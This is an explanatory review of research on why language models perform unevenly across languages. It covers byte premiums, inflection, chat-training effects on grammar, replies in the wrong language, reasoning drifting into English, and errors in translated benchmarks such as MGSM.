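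Individual premiums can be very inaccurate. In the same list, Irish has a premium of 1.97, while Scottish Gaelic, a close relative that also uses Latin letters, has a premium of 0.99. The two languages don't differ enough to explain that gap, so some of the paired Irish and English sentences probably did not match. The Georgian figure may also be too high, since it implies that Georgian needs at least 1.4 times as many characters as English.

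The extra bytes are also easy to predict. Every letter of the modern Georgian alphabet begins with the same two bytes, so a model learns those very quickly. When Arnett, Chang and Bergen compressed the texts with an ordinary file-compression program, a byte premium of 4.0 shrank to about 1.7.

They then tested whether the correction gives a better measure of how much text a model was trained on in each language. For ten multilingual models, they used each language's share of the training text to predict benchmark scores in 22 languages. Shares corrected for the byte premium predicted the scores better than uncorrected ones, but the improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.13).

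### Word endings

The dispute about grammar began in earnest with Cotterell, Mielke and colleagues (2018), in *Are All Languages Equally Hard to Language-Model?* They trained separate models on 21 languages, using European Parliament proceedings translated into all of them, so every model had to predict roughly the same content. They used two kinds of model, both older than those behind today's chatbots. One counted short sequences of words and characters, and the other was a recurrent neural network that read one character at a time.

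Cotterell and colleagues also needed a score that does not depend on spelling. The usual score, bits per character, divides the loss on a text by its length in characters. German *Putsch* and Czech *puč* are the same word. If each model needs 12 bits to predict it, the German model scores 2 bits per character and the Czech model 4, though they did equally well. Dividing both losses by six, the length of the English "putsch", gives 2 for both. This correction changed the ranking for the neural network. French looked easier than English in bits per character (0.78 against 0.85), but on the corrected measure French scored 0.92 and English tied with Danish for the lowest loss.

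Hungarian (1.09), Finnish (1.05) and German (1.04) had the highest loss. Loss was generally higher in languages with more inflection, meaning changes in a word's form that mark things like tense, number or case. By the team's count, English has 6 inflectional categories and Finnish has 198. Across the 21 languages, this count had a correlation of 0.59 with loss. When the team replaced every word with its dictionary form, the correlation disappeared (−0.13), and Finnish (0.79) became easier than English (0.83).

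Models may do worse on highly inflected languages because word endings can carry information that the English sentence lacks. The Polish word *poszłam* means "I went" when a woman is speaking, so a Polish model has to predict the speaker's sex, which an English model does not. Cotterell and colleagues said they could not tell whether highly inflected text contains more information or the models missed patterns they could have learned.

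A year later, most of the same team failed to reproduce the result. Mielke, Cotterell and colleagues (2019), in *What Kind of Language Is Hard to Language-Model?*, extended the study to 69 languages by adding 106 Bible translations, including one in Klingon. They modelled the number of bits needed for each sentence as

bits = n × e^d

The number of bits needed for a sentence is n × e^d, apart from random variation, where n is the amount of content in the sentence, which is the same in every language, and d is the difficulty of the language. A language with a d of 0.1 needs about 10.5% more bits for the same content than one with a d of 0.

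On the 21 Parliament languages, the correlation between inflection and difficulty was now only about 0.1, indistinguishable from chance. Finnish had become much easier, and Mielke and colleagues suspected this was because their models were better tuned. None of the grammatical features they tried, such as basic word order, reliably predicted difficulty. On the Bibles, the best predictor was the number of different words in the training text. The researchers suggested that a Bible may be too short for a model to learn so many words, since each model had trained on only about 17,000 verses.

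Inflection may still matter, because a language with many endings also has many different word forms. In the Parliament data, inflection and the number of word forms had a correlation of 0.69, and Mielke and colleagues acknowledged that the 2018 claim might still be right. The difficulty rankings also depended on whether the models read characters or pieces of words. German was hardest either way, but nearly all the other languages changed places. The choice of translator mattered too, as difficulty varied by about 8% across all 106 Bibles and by about 5% among the 11 German ones.

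### Equalising the text

*Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?* (Arnett and Bergen, 2024) compares two types of language, agglutinative and fusional. Agglutinative languages such as Turkish string together endings that each have one function. *Arabaları*, "the cars" as the object of a verb, is made up of *araba* (car), *-lar* (plural) and *-ı* (object). Fusional languages combine several functions in one ending, as English does with the *-s* in "walks", which marks third person, singular and present tense.

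Arnett and Bergen first confirmed that models do worse in agglutinative languages. Their best evidence came from 1,989 small models, each trained on one of 252 languages with matching numbers of tokens. They then tested three explanations.

One proposed explanation for the difficulty of agglutinative languages is that tokenisers cut their words in the wrong places, so the endings don't reach the model as separate units. A test on 22 languages measured how often the tokeniser cut words between the stem and the ending, as in "book|s" rather than "boo|ks". It did so in 66% of cases in the agglutinative languages and 53% in the fusional ones, the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

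Another possible explanation was that tokenisers are less efficient in agglutinative languages. Agglutinative text did need more tokens for the same content, but only 3.5% more, and languages that needed more tokens did not have higher losses. How evenly a text used the tokens in the vocabulary explained a small part of the gap.

The remaining explanation was that the models had been trained on less content, since equal numbers of tokens do not mean equal content. Arnett and Bergen tested this with Goldfish, a set of single-language models whose developers had scaled each language's training text by its byte premium. They compared perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 100 equally likely tokens. Across 154 languages, average perplexity was 143.6 for agglutinative languages and 132.6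 for fusional ones, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). They concluded that neither type is harder to learn and that the apparent gap came from mismeasured amounts of text.

That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. Perplexity was still 8% higher for one type, and if the two types were really equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about once in 13 attempts. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux, 2025) raises a more serious problem. The Goldfish models also had a larger vocabulary than the earlier ones, a different tokeniser and a different selection of languages, any of which could have narrowed the gap. Only three languages appeared in all three of Arnett and Bergen's tests. A clean experiment would train two otherwise identical models for each language, one on the scaled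 amount of text and one on the unscaled amount.

Poelman and colleagues also object to comparing perplexity between languages, even on translations. A translator could turn one Spanish question into either "Do you know how to play chess" or "Can you play chess". If the Spanish model had a perplexity of 20, and the English model had 22 on the longer version and 18 on the shorter one, the translator's choice would decide which language looked easier. This objection also applies to the 2018 and 2019 studies, although averaging over thousands of sentences should cancel out some of the translators' choices.

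They offer a different explanation for the gap, based on how many tokens can follow a given token inside a word. In Parliament text the average was 2.1 for English and 7.1 for Finnish, and the three agglutinative languages in the sample had the highest averages. More possible continuations should make the next token harder to predict. But they did not train models to check whether this measure predicts the loss.

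Part of this disagreement is about what to hold equal. If Turkish and English models have read the same number of tokens, grammar can make Turkish harder by spreading the same content over more tokens. Scaling by the byte premium compensates for longer text, but Poelman and colleagues argue that this removes some of the effect of grammar instead of showing that there was none. The disagreement hardly matters to a developer with plenty of Turkish text, because adding more solves the problem either way.

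Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) reviewed this literature in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* and mostly sided with Arnett and Bergen. They found that gaps between languages often shrink when researchers equalise how they split and encode text and how much of it a model reads. Arnett and Bergen's study is one of their main sources for this finding, so the review shares its weaknesses. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) still calls it unclear whether models can learn all languages equally well.

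### Tests on finished chatbots

Studies of commercial chatbots can show which languages the chatbots handle poorly, but they can't control for the amount of training text in each language, because the companies don't disclose it. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, all released in 2024 or early 2025, in 12 languages from five families. Native-speaker linguists adapted 40 short English scenarios, such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", each followed by a question like "did Mary deceive Lucy?" Each model took the test 40 times, and 40 native speakers of each language took it once. The table shows estimated accuracy in percent, with the languages ordered by the average of the three models.

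| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Russian | 97 | 81 | 91 | 90 |
| German | 94 | 87 | 82 | 88 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Dutch | 95 | 77 | 89 | 85 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Chinese | 97 | 89 | 86 | 73 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
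| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

English came sixth for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3, but was level with the leaders for Grok-3. Turkish scored higher than English with DeepSeek-V3 and lower with the other two models, so agglutinative grammar had no consistent effect. Scores in Japanese were close to what guessing yes or no would give. Japanese speakers made the fewest mistakes of any group, so a faulty translation is unlikely to be the cause.

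Moskvina and colleagues tried to explain the ranking by the number of speakers, the script, and each language's distance from English and from Spanish, measured by shared vocabulary. Closeness to Spanish predicted higher accuracy for all three models, while closeness to English had a weaker effect for two of them and the opposite effect for GPT-4o. But they chose Spanish as a reference point after seeing that it did best, so the choice itself accounts for some of this relationship. They also found that the number of speakers mattered more for languages in non-Latin scripts, but the sample has only five of those. The thousands of answers per language make the effects look very certain, but any conclusion about languages in general is based on a sample of only 12.

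They attribute the Greek and Japanese scores to a combination of script and limited data. Limited data is plausible for Greek but not for Japanese, which is in Joshi and colleagues' top class for resources. It also can't explain why Spanish and Italian beat English, which they suggest may be because tokenisers suit some languages better than others. They did not count tokens, but they cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which models searched long documents in 26 languages. Romance languages did better than English there too, but Slavic languages moved ahead of Romance ones when the researchers matched the documents by amount of text instead of number of tokens. The unit of measurement can therefore change a ranking, but this does not explain the Japanese scores. The scenarios also use only a narrow range of sentence structures, so a model could fail them and still understand most Japanese.

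*Evaluating Modern Large Language Models on Low-Resource and Morphologically Rich Languages* (Xia, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models from 2023 and 2024 in Turkish, Japanese and Cantonese. Turkish has complicated word endings, Japanese mixes three scripts, and Cantonese has little written text because many of its speakers write in standard Chinese. On 100 factual questions per language, all seven models scored highest in Turkish and lowest in Cantonese. GPT-4o got 85% in Turkish, 82% in Japanese and 78% in Cantonese, while the much smaller Mistral 7B got 55%, 50% and 30%.

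Small models often got Turkish case and plural endings wrong, but scarce text seems to have hurt performance more than difficult grammar. Some of the Cantonese errors came from GPT-4 answering in Mandarin or English, which the researchers marked as wrong. Xia and colleagues advise against comparing absolute scores between languages because the questions were different in each one, and some of the Cantonese questions were about local culture. With 100 questions, GPT-4o's three-point difference between Turkish and Japanese is also well within the margin of error. The small models' large drop in Cantonese is harder to dismiss, since GPT-4o answered most of the same questions correctly.

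### More text, another tokeniser or another kind of model

People who call a language "hard" for a model may mean that the model needs more text to learn it, that the language needs a different tokeniser, or that a certain kind of model cannot learn it from any amount of text.

Some languages clearly need more text when it is measured in bytes, as the byte premium shows. Arnett and Bergen and their critics disagree about whether any language still needs more after correcting for this. Longpre and colleagues found nearly parallel curves, but these do not settle the dispute, because one curve can still sit above another. Results from *BLiMPPI* (2026) suggest that any such difference is small compared with the effect of data. The test uses minimal pairs built on words like "any" and "ever", such as "I haven't seen any" and the unacceptable "I have seen any". All the models reached the top of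 the scale in languages with a great deal of text, including heavily inflected Russian. In low-resource languages, only single-language models and multilingual models with more balanced training text did so. If these languages were inherently too hard, the single-language models should have failed as well.

The case for different tokenisers is strongest for languages whose scripts have few entries in the vocabulary. The evidence is mixed for grammar. Mielke and colleagues found that the best number of merges in byte-pair encoding ranged from 20% of the number of different words in Estonian to 90% in Italian and Portuguese, but tuning it separately for each language hardly changed the difficulty scores. Shani and colleagues cite work from 2021 in which splitting words between stems and endings narrowed the gap for languages with many case endings. Arnett and Bergen list studies that found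 such splits helped in Latvian and Arabic but not in Turkish and Czech, and studies of Korean with conflicting results.

The only support for the idea that a given architecture can't learn some languages comes from invented languages. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on English and on altered versions of it that no human community could speak, such as English with its words shuffled. The model always learned unaltered English best. It did worst when the words were shuffled randomly, and only slightly worse than on unaltered English when the word order was reversed.

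Later work makes this look less like a boundary between human and inhuman languages. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the experiment to several languages, and GPT-2 had more trouble with ordinary Russian and Italian than with any of the altered versions of the other languages. That comparison relies on perplexity across languages, so Poelman and colleagues' objection applies to it. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that GPT-2 separates possible languages from impossible ones.

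A limit seen in a small model may also disappear in a larger one. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026) reports that larger models learned the altered languages far better than small ones did, and learned fully reversed text as efficiently as natural language, sometimes more efficiently. Randomly shuffled text remained the hardest to learn, because shuffling destroys part of a sentence's meaning, which no real language does.

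## What does chat training do to a model's weaker languages?

Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a chatbot, uses much less text than pretraining, and most of that text is in English. This stage can worsen the model's grammar, and it often fails to teach the model which language to answer in.

### What post-training data contain

People can write the instructions and replies used in post-training, but having a strong model write them is cheaper. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), the technical report on an open European model, describes about 10.6 million post-training examples. English makes up 60% of them, code, maths and science 20%, and all other languages together 20%, or about 2.1 million examples. *The Art of Asking* (2025) describes a deliberately more multilingual mixture of about 590,000 examples, of which 48% is model-generated multilingual data and most of the rest is in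 English.

Examples that people wrote in their own language are much rarer. The Aya Dataset has 204,000 of them in 65 languages, an average of about 3,100 per language, but only 688 are in Chichewa, a major language of Malawi. *BYOL* reports no known large human-made set for Chichewa or Māori, so it uses machine-translated English examples. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) does the same for Wolof, a language of Senegal, and had native speakers check a sample. It uses Aya's few thousand Wolof examples for testing instead of training, because there are few public tests of Wolof.

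Developers also use translation for languages with plenty of text. *Beyond Bilingual Transfer* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to write about 200,000 multiple-choice examples based on English web text, then translate them into Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Training on such data gives a model translated questions based on English text, but few of the requests that a Korean speaker would actually make.

### Grammar before and after chat training

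In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet compared base models with their chat versions in six open-weight families, including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5. They used MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 minimal pairs in 101 languages, each testing whether a verb or participle agrees with its subject. One English pair contrasts "Many details remain to be worked out" with "Many details remains to be worked out". The largest Gemma 4 base model gave the correct sentence a higher probability, but its chat version gave the wrong one a higher probability.

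They scored every pair by four methods. Three compare the probabilities of the two sentences when they appear on their own, after a line in English that names the language, and after the same line in the language itself. The fourth asks the model to answer 1 or 2 for which sentence is correct. Guessing would score 50% on all four.

The table shows results for the sentences on their own, averaged over the largest model in each family. The last column, calculated from these averages, subtracts the 50% that guessing would give and shows how much of the remaining score the chat model lost.

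| Text in Common Crawl | Languages | Base model | Chat model | Points lost | Share of above-chance score lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 100 billion tokens | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% | 3.3 | 7% |
| 1 to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% | 3.9 | 9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 4.2 | 13% |
| Up to 10 million | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% | 2.8 | 18% |

Chen and Jumelet conclude that chat training harms low-resource languages the most. The languages with the least text did lose the most as a share of what the base models knew, but they lost the fewest percentage points, because the base models knew little of their grammar to begin with. A comparison of individual pairs supports the conclusion. Among pairs that the base models had judged with equal confidence, the odds that the chat version got one wrong were 2.3 to 4.3 times higher in the group of languages with the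 least text than in the group with the most. The group with the least text also includes dead languages such as Gothic and Hittite, so its average is a poor guide to living languages with little text.

The damage varied widely between model families. TinyAya, a small multilingual model from Cohere, lost 1.4% of its above-chance score on average across languages, while the largest Gemma 4 lost 30.9%, so chat training doesn't have to do much harm. The developers have not documented their post-training, so nobody outside the companies can say what caused the difference.

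Part of Gemma 4's loss may come from the test's format. The base models read the bare sentences, while the chat models read them inside a chat format, where an isolated sentence is unusual. When Gemma 4 was asked directly which sentence was correct, its accuracy fell only from 84.4% before chat training to 82.3% after it. Across the six model families, accuracy on this question hardly changed (70.1% before and 69.6% after).

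Most chat models still scored lower when asked for an answer than when judged by their probabilities. The average across the six families was 78.3% by probability and 69.6% by answering, and for Llama 3 the scores were 79.2% and 57.3%. Chen and Jumelet call this difference the inarticulate gap, which Song and colleagues had found in English in 2025. Chat training is not the only cause, since base models also have the gap. Gemma 4's chat version showed the reverse, scoring higher by answering than by probability.

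The gap is hard to detect in low-resource languages. In the smallest Gemma 3 chat model, it was 22.8 points in the seven languages with the most text and 3.5 points in the group with the least, where accuracy measured from the probabilities was itself close to chance. Adding a line in the language being tested raised the chat models' average from 78.3% to 80.6%, with the largest gains in low-resource languages. These results cover only agreement, a small part of grammar, and the researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning in the models that offer it.

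### Replies in the wrong language

A more obvious problem for users is language confusion, when a chatbot answers wholly or partly in a language they did not ask for. It can answer a French question entirely in English, switch languages for a sentence or line partway through a reply, or use a single word from another language. Zhang, Huang and colleagues give the example of a Korean sentence about police officers entering a yard, with the word "yard" in English.

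Researchers measure these levels with different tools. A language-identification program can label a whole reply or a line fairly reliably, but a single word is often too short to identify. Word-level tests therefore usually check only the script, so they catch a Chinese character in a Hebrew sentence but miss an English word in a Spanish one.

The line-level pass rate, the usual score for lines, also has two definitions. *ReCoVeR the Target Language* (Sterz, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the percentage of lines in the right language. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) defines it as the proportion of replies in which every line is in the right language. A ten-line reply with one line in the wrong language scores 90% by the first definition and zero by the second, so figures from different papers may not be comparable.

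Zhang, Huang and colleagues measured how often commercial models produce characters from the wrong script in *Language Confusion Gate* (2025). They had the models translate English sentences into languages such as Arabic, Hebrew and Korean, using only sentences whose human translations contained no Latin letters. They counted a translation as confused if it had even one character from the wrong script. Among three models from 2025, Latin letters appeared in 0.35% of translations by Claude Sonnet 4, 0.67% by the chat version of GPT-5 and 5.07% by the largest Qwen3. Qwen3 also put Chinese or Japanese characters into 2.27% of its translations.

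The researchers, most of whom work on Qwen at Alibaba, then examined Qwen3-8B at "confusion points", where a token in the wrong language is among the candidates for the next token. The wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of these points, but a token in the right language was among the top three at 99.29% of them. So the model nearly always has a suitable continuation available but often gives it too little probability.

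The simplest remedy, always picking the most probable token, helps little because that token is wrong at more than half of the confusion points. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, the share of translations with stray Chinese or Japanese characters fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%.

One reason a model picks the wrong token is the way it scores tokens. The score depends on how well a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, matches the model's internal state, and on the embedding's length as a vector. A longer embedding raises the score of any token that fits even moderately well. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens have embeddings among the longest 5% in the vocabulary, compared with 0.14% of tokens from scripts other than Chinese, Japanese and Latin. Embedding length can't explain why a model would confuse English with Chinese, since both have many long embeddings.

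If the right token is nearly always close to the top, a program can block the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to predict, at each step, which of four groups of tokens is acceptable: Chinese and Japanese, Latin, symbols, or everything else. They trained it on the model's own top candidates, after removing the effect of embedding length. With this gate, the share of Qwen3-8B's translations with stray Latin letters fell from 12.1% to 2.0%, and the share with Chinese or Japanese characters fell from 4.5% to 0.1%. Translation quality did not change. Retraining Qwen3-8B to prefer replies in a single language reduced language confusion less, and the model's score on a multilingual knowledge exam fell from 61.4% to 57.3%.

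The gate also blocks some foreign words that belong in the text, such as "Python", which Korean speakers write in Latin letters. On sentences whose human translations contain Latin letters, 46% of Qwen3-8B's translations contained them without the gate and 26% with it, compared with 38% of the human translations. The gate cannot separate languages that share a script, such as Spanish and English, or two small languages in the fourth group.

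Sterz and colleagues avoid the problem of shared scripts by changing the model's internal state instead. They average the state over many texts in one language, then subtract the average over all languages, which leaves numbers specific to that language. Adding these numbers to the state while the model writes makes it more likely to use that language. In tests on 18 languages, this reduced language confusion and largely preserved accuracy.

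### Right answer, wrong language

A chatbot can also give the right answer in a language the user cannot read. *CURE-MED* (Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) scores correctness and language separately on 15,774 medical questions in 13 languages. GPT-4o drafted the questions from a US government health site, and native speakers and medical experts checked them. GPT-4o also judged whether each answer was medically correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The language score recorded whether the final answer was in the language of the question. The table shows both scores for three of the commercial models.

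| Language | GPT-5 mini: correct / right language | Claude 3 Haiku: correct / right language | Gemini 2.5 Pro: correct / right language |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| French | 94% / 99% | 91% / 99% | 24% / 5% |
| Hausa | 90% / 43% | 56% / 73% | 4% / 1% |
| Amharic | 42% / 25% | 70% / 92% | 1% / 2% |
| Yoruba | 57% / 32% | 26% / 68% | 2% / 2% |
| All 13 languages | 81% / 75% | 73% / 93% | 11% / 4% |

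GPT-5 mini's results in Hausa show why it is useful to score correctness and answer language separately. It got 90% of the questions right, but fewer than half of its answers were in Hausa. Claude 3 Haiku, a much older model, got fewer right but answered in Hausa more often. Which model serves a Hausa speaker better depends on whether that person also reads English.

In Onyame and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in the requested language only about 2% of the time in Amharic and Yoruba, and 5% in French. They present the Amharic and Yoruba results as a failure in low-resource languages, but a fault in the set-up, such as replies cut off before the final answer, would explain the results better than a weakness in those languages. The model also got only 24% of the French questions right, against 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model from the same company. In Zhang and colleagues'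 translation test, Gemini 2.5 Pro used the right script in more than 99% of cases.

In a different test, *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and the newer Gemini 3 Pro replied in the right language nearly every time when the prompt named it. The paper tested only Korean and English, so this result doesn't settle how these models behave in Hausa or Amharic.

### Why models reason in English

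Many recent chatbots write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and that reasoning is often in English whatever the user's language. The training data is part of the cause. *It's All Training* (2026) generated a large training set that was about 20% non-English, but kept the reasoning in English even when the question was in another language.

Models also drift into English when nobody trains them to. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes training a small Llama model on grade-school maths problems in Ukrainian. The model made several attempts at each problem, and training rewarded correct answers in any language, making similar attempts more likely. Over the course of training, the share of Ukrainian words in the model's reasoning fell from 82.9% to 0.3%, while the share of test problems it solved rose from 53.8% to 70.9%. A few of the attempts had happened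 to be in English, and these succeeded more often, so training reinforced them.

Harder problems speed up the switch. A small Qwen model trained on easy problems in Korean still did 94% of its reasoning in Korean. When the researchers added harder problems, that share fell to 14.5%, and accuracy on a set of competition-style problems rose from 27.1% to 46.7%. But the switch did not simply follow the amount of text in each language. The Llama model stopped reasoning in Ukrainian but continued in Thai, while the Qwen model did the opposite.

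Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, found the same pattern in finished models. They told the models to reason and answer in the user's language, then scored the language of the reasoning and the answer separately. A small DeepSeek model reasoned in Bengali on 97.9% of easy maths problems but only 1.6% of medium ones, and its answers also switched language. Its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%, although the problems were harder. In Swahili, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% when the model stopped using Swahili. A test that records only accuracy would make this look like an improvement in Swahili.

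A model can reason in English and still answer in the user's language. In the same experiment, one version of Qwen3 never reasoned in Arabic, yet for each of the eight languages, at least 90% of its final answers were in the right language, even on the hardest problems. This may be the best arrangement for someone who only needs the answer, but an Arabic speaker who doesn't read English can't check the reasoning.

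Developers can make a model reason in the user's language by telling it to in the prompt or by rewarding it during training. Rewards work well. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), models rewarded for reasoning in the language they were trained on did so in 94.9% of attempts. Accuracy usually falls, though. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that forcing the user's language lowers accuracy on reasoning-heavy tasks, especially in low-resource languages, but helps on questions about local culture. In the Ukrainian experiment, an extra reward for staying in Ukrainian almost completely prevented the switch to English, but accuracy improved less. The token premium also costs more when reasoning is longer, because the model has to write every step in the language with the higher premium.

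Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when they reason in a local language instead of English. *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages, found that reasoning in English was always at least as accurate as reasoning in the local language, and that the gap was wider for languages with fewer resources. The leading commercial models gained less from English than the open-weight ones did.

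Training can also reduce the drop in scores that comes from reasoning in the user's language. *MET* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, found that telling a model to reason in the user's language lowered its score by 2.17 points on average. After further training, the model reasoned in the user's language about 90% of the time, up from less than 1%, and scored 1.23 points higher than the original model had when free to use English. Moral questions depend more on local culture than maths does, so this result may not carry over to maths. Models can also be trained to choose a language for each problem. Those in *x1* (2026) mostly used the user's language more often where the original model had done badly, for example in Bengali, Swahili and Thai.

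### Users who mix languages

Many bilingual people mix languages in one message. Oh and colleagues looked at 335 real chatbot conversations that mixed Korean and English, and only 45 (13%) specified the language of the reply. People can usually tell from the message which language is wanted. Someone who asks a question in English but writes "warm-up sets" in Korean expects an English answer. Someone who pastes in an English article and asks in Korean for a summary wants the summary in Korean, but someone who pastes in an English draft and asks in Korean for corrections wants the draft back in English.

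The researchers built a test from such cases and had native speakers confirm the expected language. When asked how much a wrong choice would matter, people said that for over 90% of the prompts they would at least start naming the language they wanted in later messages.

The chatbots often replied in the wrong language, usually another language when the user wanted English. When an English question contained a few Korean words, Gemini 3 Pro answered in English only 21.7% of the time and GPT-5.1 24.4%. With Chinese words, GPT-5.1 answered in English 8.8% of the time. This is the opposite of the drift towards English seen in reasoning models.

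Oh and colleagues found that the models relied on superficial clues, such as the share of letters in each script and the language of the last word. Chat training seems to add to the problem. In the two open-weight families they checked, Qwen2.5 and OLMo 3.1, models trained on human preferences answered in English less often than their base versions when English was expected. Their replies also more often contained letters and sentences from unrelated languages, such as Japanese or Russian.

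Text that the user did not write can have the same effect. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026), Marwah, Garimella and colleagues put one irrelevant Hindi sentence, which told the model to ignore it, before English trivia questions. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters used Hindi script in 58% of its replies, while the other four models almost never did. Automatic scoring marked most of the Hindi-script replies wrong. When Marwah and colleagues rechecked all 291 by hand, they found that the model was still correct on 120 of the 148 questions it had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence. A chatbot that searches the web often reads pages in several languages, so this could happen without the user typing any Hindi.

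Oh and colleagues tried two ways to fix the guessing. One was to add rules for choosing the language to the instructions a developer gives the model. This raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on English questions with Korean words from 21.7% to 96.5%, but lowered Qwen2.5's from 75.2% to 26.0%. The other was to train OLMo 3.1 a little more, using 1,079 pairs of replies in which only one reply was in the expected language. Its score rose from 57.4% to 66.3% on the same questions, and from 32.5% to 49.1% on English questions with Chinese words, which were not in the extra training.

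The right reply language can also depend on who is asking. *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* (2026) trains models to consider a user's first language and how well they know their second. For users with limited or working knowledge of the second language, a reply passes only if it is mainly in their first language. After this training, the models did worse for users with native-level command of both. Users can prevent most wrong guesses by naming the language they want. When Oh and colleagues named a language, all five models they tested replied in that language almost every time.

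## Can a translated exam show how well a model handles a language?

The usual way to measure a language gap is to translate an English exam and give the same model both versions. Because the questions are the same, a lower score in Swahili should reflect the language rather than harder questions. These translated benchmarks are also cheap to make, because one answer key serves every language and a program can translate one exam into forty languages. Native benchmarks, which people write in each language from local sources, don't ask the same questions in every language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) gives the example of INCLUDE, a native test that might examine German on driving licences and French on something else.

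Four translated exams are in wide use. MMMLU is OpenAI's version of MMLU, an English exam of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, translated by professionals into 14 languages. Global-MMLU is a version of MMLU in 42 languages, made with Google Translate, and people corrected only about a fifth of the text. MMLU-ProX is a translation of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. MGSM has 250 school maths problems, translated by professionals from English into ten languages.

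### A second look at MGSM

For *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google gave MGSM to 11 models. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 95.2% in Swahili but only 80.0% in French, which has far more training text than Swahili. Most of the other models also did surprisingly badly in French, so the team began to suspect that the test was at fault.

Part of the problem was the scoring. Models write out their reasoning, so a program has to find the final number in the reply. The team had used a common script from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The script deletes all commas, takes the last number after the word for "Answer", treats a full stop as a decimal point and drops any zeros at the end of a decimal. This works for an English "2,000", which becomes 2000. But a model answering in French may write "2.000", using a dot to mark the thousands. The script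 turns this into 2, so a correct answer counts as wrong. It also turns "2 000" into "000" and a price of "18,00" into 1800.

The team wrote a replacement that takes the last number in the reply, drops two zeros after a comma or dot, and deletes the remaining separators. It works because every answer in MGSM is a whole number, and the team warns against using it unchanged on other tests. With no other change, GPT-5's French score rose from 80.0% to 90.0%. In Bengali, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 often wrote its answers in Bengali digits, and converting them raised its score from 45.2% to 86.4%.

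The translations also contained errors. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". In the German version, "each additional glass" costs 60%. Sixteen glasses would cost $64 by the English rule (eight at $5 and eight at $3) but $50 by the German one (one at $5 and 15 at $3), so a model that understood the German perfectly would be marked wrong. Another German problem asked how many girls are Girl Scouts, while the English asked how many are not. Some errors did little harm, such as one that turned Tuesday into Thursday, because most models worked out which day was meant.

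The English originals also had faults, and the team reworded 22 of the 250 questions. One asked how long it takes to prepare some potatoes without saying whether the answer should be in minutes or seconds. The table shows scores in percent before and after the team corrected the questions and the scoring.

| Model | English | French | Bengali | Swahili |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 99.6 | 80.0 → 98.4 | 94.4 → 99.2 | 95.2 → 98.4 |
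| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.8 → 99.6 | 88.4 → 100.0 | 95.6 → 99.2 | 93.2 → 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4 → 100.0 | 86.8 → 98.0 | 45.2 → 91.2 | 86.4 → 91.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94.4 → 97.2 | 79.2 → 93.2 | 74.0 → 85.6 | 81.2 → 85.2 |
| GPT OSS 20B | 97.6 → 99.6 | 84.4 → 97.6 | 82.4 → 94.8 | 75.6 → 81.2 |

GPT-5's gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2 points, a difference of three problems out of 250. For the strongest models, flaws in the test had caused almost all of the gap.

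Weaker models still did worse in Swahili than in English. GPT OSS 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 18.4 points lower, a difference of 46 problems. The corrections had raised its Swahili score by only 5.6 points. Gemma 3 12B scored 12 points lower. The strongest models now solve nearly every problem in every language, so MGSM can no longer show differences between them. Peter and colleagues note that harder tests might still reveal large gaps.

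The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. The team looked for faults in problems that most of the strong models got wrong. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate those problems again, and if the models still failed, they repeated the process or reworded the English. Stopping when the models succeed tends to raise scores, and Gemini's Swahili may also be easier for models than a human translator's. Neither effect applies to the 10 points that GPT-5 gained in French from the new scoring alone, because the questions had not changed.

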